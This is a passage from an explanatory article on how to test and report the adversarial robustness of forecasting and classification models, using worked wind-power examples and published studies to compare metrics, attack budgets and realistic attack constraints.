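A tester should also combine different kinds of attack, including at least one that doesn't use gradients, and keep the strongest result for each forecast. Suppose one attack causes errors of 10 and 2 on two forecasts, and another causes errors of 3 and 9. Each attack has a mean error of 6, but an attacker who can run both will cause errors of 10 and 9, a mean of 9.5.

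Running every attack at full length would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues start with no attacks and repeatedly give more computation to whichever attack adds the most per unit of computation. Some attacks end up with only a tenth or a fifth of the maximum, because running them longer hardly helps. They compared the resulting combinations with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 classifiers that they had not used to choose the combinations. The largest combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 under the Euclidean norm and on 10 under the maximum norm. However, these combinations measure only the worst case that a known pool of attacks can find.

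### One budget

A score measured at a single attack budget gives only one point on the curve of error against budget. Suppose two wind power models and a constant forecast have the following RMSEs, as percentages of capacity, under the strongest known attack. The top row shows the budget, which is the largest change in wind speed that the attacker may make, in metres per second.

| Budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
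|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 5 | 8 | 14 | 25 | 40 |
| Steady model | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| Constant forecast | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The accurate model does better at a budget of 0.25 and worse at 0.5, so a tester who reports only one of these budgets determines which model looks better.

Scionis and colleagues found such reversals among real classifiers strengthened against attacks when they varied the budget around the value used in a public ranking. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 of 20 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking under the Euclidean norm. On the larger ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places under the maximum norm. The problem was less severe in some cases. Under the maximum norm, only one pair of curves crossed at budgets above the usual one.

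To draw a robustness curve for an image classifier, the tester searches for the smallest change to each image that makes the classifier wrong. The curve shows the share of images that need a change larger than each budget. A regression model has no label to flip, so the tester must first decide what counts as failure, for example a forecast shift of 10% of capacity. Suppose the smallest changes in wind speed that shift three forecasts this far are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 metres per second for one model, and 0.5 for all three forecasts for another. At a budget of 0.4, two of the first model's forecasts hold, as do all three of the second model's. At 0.55, two of the first model's forecasts still hold, but none of the second model's do.

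The area under each curve summarises all budgets. It equals the average smallest change, which is 0.53 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. Scionis and colleagues' Defense Optimality Index divides each model's area by that of an imaginary model that does as well on each input as the pool's best model for that input. Here the smallest changes for the imaginary model are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.63, so the two real models score 0.84 and 0.79. The division does not change the ranking, and adding a better model to the pool can lower the scores, so they are comparable only within one pool.

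The area under a robustness curve can mislead because it also gives a model credit for withstanding changes that no attacker could hide. If the curve for a wind power model covers changes in wind speed of up to 10 metres per second, most of its area comes from changes that any forecaster would notice. The tester should cut the curve off at a plausible limit and publish it along with the area.

A curve can also reveal a weak attack if the measured error falls at a larger budget. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for decisions based on predicted outcomes, the worst case never improves as the budget grows. A drop in error therefore means that the search missed a more damaging attack, as with the targeted attacks that overshot.

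### A minimum standard of performance

In the example above, the constant forecast has a perfect PRS of 1.00 at every budget. At a budget of 0.5, the steady model scores 0.61 and the accurate model 0.17, yet both are more accurate than the constant forecast.

Real models show a milder form of this. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* reports these mean squared errors for four road traffic forecasting models, before and after the paper's own attack.

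| Model | Clean | Attacked | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegRNN | 0.694 | 0.722 | 4.0% |
| FreTS | 0.564 | 0.613 | 8.5% |
| iTransformer | 0.412 | 0.459 | 11.4% |
| TimesNet | 0.611 | 0.705 | 15.5% |

SegRNN has the smallest percentage rise in error but the largest error under attack. The iTransformer looks almost three times as fragile by that measure, but its error under attack is smaller than any other model's error without an attack.

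The plain errors reveal the problem, but a tester may still want one number. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, propose one for classifiers that gives no credit for performance too poor to be useful. They give the example of a system that reads handwritten addresses for a postal service. If more than 5% of its readings are wrong, the mistakes cost more than the system saves. Expected viable performance (EVP) is the area under the performance curve up to the budget at which performance first drops below such a threshold:

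$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau)=\int_0^{D_\tau} a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

Here a(ε) is the model's performance under attacks of size ε, τ is the threshold, and D_τ is the smallest attack size at which a(ε) is below τ. Apart from a constant factor, the result is the expected performance if every attack size up to some large maximum is equally likely and unusable performance counts as zero. A tester who knows that small attacks are more common can give them more weight.

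Which model has the highest EVP can depend on the accuracy threshold. McCoppin and colleagues compared ordinary training with three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the application needs an accuracy above about 95%, the ordinarily trained classifier has the highest EVP. Between 85% and 95%, a classifier trained against small attacks scores highest, and as the threshold falls further, the highest score goes to classifiers trained against successively larger attacks.

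McCoppin and colleagues say that other performance measures can replace accuracy, but they don't discuss regression. To carry the idea over, the tester needs a measure that rises as error falls. One candidate is skill, which is 1 minus the model's RMSE divided by that of a constant forecast. In the wind example, an RMSE of 10% of capacity is a skill of 0.5, and an RMSE of 15% is a skill of 0.25. If straight lines connect the RMSEs in the table, the EVPs are:

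| Model | Errors up to 10% are usable | Errors up to 15% are usable |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Steady model | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Constant forecast | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The constant forecast's score is no longer misleading. A grid operator who cannot tolerate errors above 10% should prefer the accurate model, and one who can tolerate errors of 15% should prefer the steady model.

For a targeted attack, the tester could plot the remaining distance to the target instead of the skill. The tester would still need the accuracy requirement, because a constant forecast never moves toward a target either. A sharp threshold also treats errors of 9.9% and 10.1% very differently, which few applications would justify. McCoppin and colleagues intend to study softer thresholds.

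### Averages and worst cases

Suppose an attack on three models produces the following errors in 100 forecasts, as percentages of capacity.

| Errors under attack | Mean | Mean of the worst tenth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 5, nine of 20, one of 90 | 7.2 | 27 | 90 |
| 90 of 4, ten of 40 | 7.6 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 of 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8 |

The ranking by mean error is the exact reverse of the ranking by worst error. The mean hides rare, large errors, while the worst error depends on a single forecast and tends to grow with the size of the test set. The mean of the worst tenth of errors is a compromise that reflects serious failures without depending entirely on one of them.

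Harikumar and colleagues report the mean, the worst tenth and the worst case. They study decisions such as which treatment to give a patient, where a regression model predicts the outcome of each option from measurements, some of which may be wrong. In a simulation, they compared ways of choosing which further data to collect before deciding. One existing method made the best decisions on unaltered data but did much worse when the measurements could vary by up to 0.3. Their own method, which looks for decisions that stay good under such changes, came first on all three measures. At a budget of 0.5, its lead was largest in the worst case and the worst tenth, so the mean alone would have understated the difference.

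Their "worst case" is an average over patients of each patient's worst outcome. A tester who uses the term should say which results the maximum covers.

Averaging over attack methods is harder to defend, because a failed attack then counts as evidence of robustness. AURORA's score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: targeted success, changed predictions and lost accuracy. In Silva and colleagues' test of the traffic classifier, the strongest attack for each aim gave 84.5%, 89.2% and 88.6%, for a score of 13, or "not robust". Averaging over four attack methods instead gives 65, or "robust", even though one of the four never changed a prediction. A tester could therefore bring any model close to 100 by adding attacks that fail.

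Like the PRS, AURORA measures the loss of accuracy relative to clean accuracy, so a classifier that always gives the same answer can score 100. AURORA also averages its percentages, so a good result on one can offset a bad result on another. The harmonic mean in TARS largely prevents this. For example, Attack A on the trader's forecast hit its target and changed the forecast completely without reducing accuracy. An AURORA-style score would be 100 − (100 + 100 + 0)/3 = 33, while the TARS is 0.

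### Attacks that could not happen

Silva and colleagues ran a second test with attacks designed for images. One of these, HopSkipJumpAttack, changed the class of 81.8% of the traffic records, compared with 42.9% for a version adapted to tabular data. But it did so by writing numbers as high as 247,739 into fields that can only contain 0 or 1. AURORA's discount for unrealistic inputs cut the 81.8% to 0.12%.

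Discounting impossible successes can make a model look more robust than it is. Once the discount had removed nearly all of them, the classifier scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case, far better than the 13 it scored against suitable attacks. Silva and colleagues warn against reading the higher scores as robustness. As well as discarding impossible attacks, the tester has to run possible ones.

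In forecasting, each altered input can look plausible even when the inputs contradict one another. A model that forecasts from the past 96 hours uses the 2 p.m. measurement in 96 successive forecasts. Most attacks treat each forecast separately, so they may raise that measurement for one forecast and lower it for the next. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* requires the change to a measurement to be the same in every forecast that uses it. The table shows how much three attacks raised TimesNet's mean squared error on the traffic data.

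| Attack | Separate changes for each forecast | One shared change |
|---|---|---|
| ADJM | 105% | 1.2% |
| FGSM | 86% | 3.8% |
| MI-TGAM | – | 15.5% |

The fall from 105% to 1.2% exaggerates the effect of the rule. The paper made the older attacks obey it by picking one of their contradictory changes at random for each measurement. MI-TGAM, the paper's own attack, follows the rule from the start by adding up the gradients from all the forecasts that use a measurement. A fairer comparison is between 105% and MI-TGAM's 15.5%, still a reduction of about 85%.

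The relevant figure depends on where the attacker alters the data. Someone who tampers with a sensor or a stored record can change each measurement only once. Someone who intercepts the data on the way to the model could change the same measurement again for every forecast, although according to the paper such repeated tampering would be easy to detect. Even 15.5% may be too high for an attacker who alters measurements as they arrive, because MI-TGAM uses later measurements and the true future values, which that attacker would not yet have.

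Attackers may also care more about avoiding an alarm than about keeping the input change small. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* therefore allows attacks of any size that pass an anomaly detector. The paper trained three versions of an electricity forecaster, each against attacks under a different restriction. The first restriction was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the input and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The second was a detector that raised an alarm if the incoming data differed too much from earlier forecasts. The third was an ordinary limit on the input change. Without an attack, all three versions had an MAE of about 46 kilowatts.

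| Restriction | False alarms | Size of attack | MAE under attack | MAE per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4–5 a month | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Difference from forecasts | 2–3 a year | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| Limit on input change | – | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

Dividing the error by the size of the attack makes sense only if the error keeps growing in proportion to the attack. If a forecast can never be off by more than 100 kilowatts, an attack of size 200 that causes this error has a ratio of 0.5, and one of size 1,000 has a ratio of 0.1, although the damage is the same. The paper concludes that the autoencoder gives the strongest protection because it has the lowest error per unit of attack. A grid operator would probably disagree, because the autoencoder let through an attack 2.7 times as large as the second detector did, so the error was twice as high, and it also raised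 more false alarms.

The attacker's goals need as much scrutiny as the attacker's means. Silva and colleagues aimed their targeted attacks at the class for harmless traffic, which is what an intruder would want. Goals are harder to choose in regression, where any number could be a target, and leaving out even one can make a model look more robust than it is. If Heinrich and colleagues had left out the band from 0.25 to 0.5 of capacity, the lowest TARS of their adversarially trained CNN would have been 0.61 instead of 0.46. A threat analysis before the test reduces this risk, and testers should also list the goals they considered but did not test.

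### What an evaluation should report

- The clean and attacked errors in the output's own unit, next to the error of a constant forecast.
- The distance to each target or band before and after the attack, separately from the loss of accuracy.
- Every attack tried, with its step size and number of steps or queries, and the strongest result for each forecast.
- A curve over several budgets, with the norm and the reason for the largest budget.
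- The largest error that users could tolerate, and who decided it.
- The mean, the mean of the worst tenth and the worst case, with a note of what each one covers.
- Which inputs the attacker can alter, whether the changes agree across overlapping time windows, and which detector they have to pass.
- How and when the tester chose the targets.
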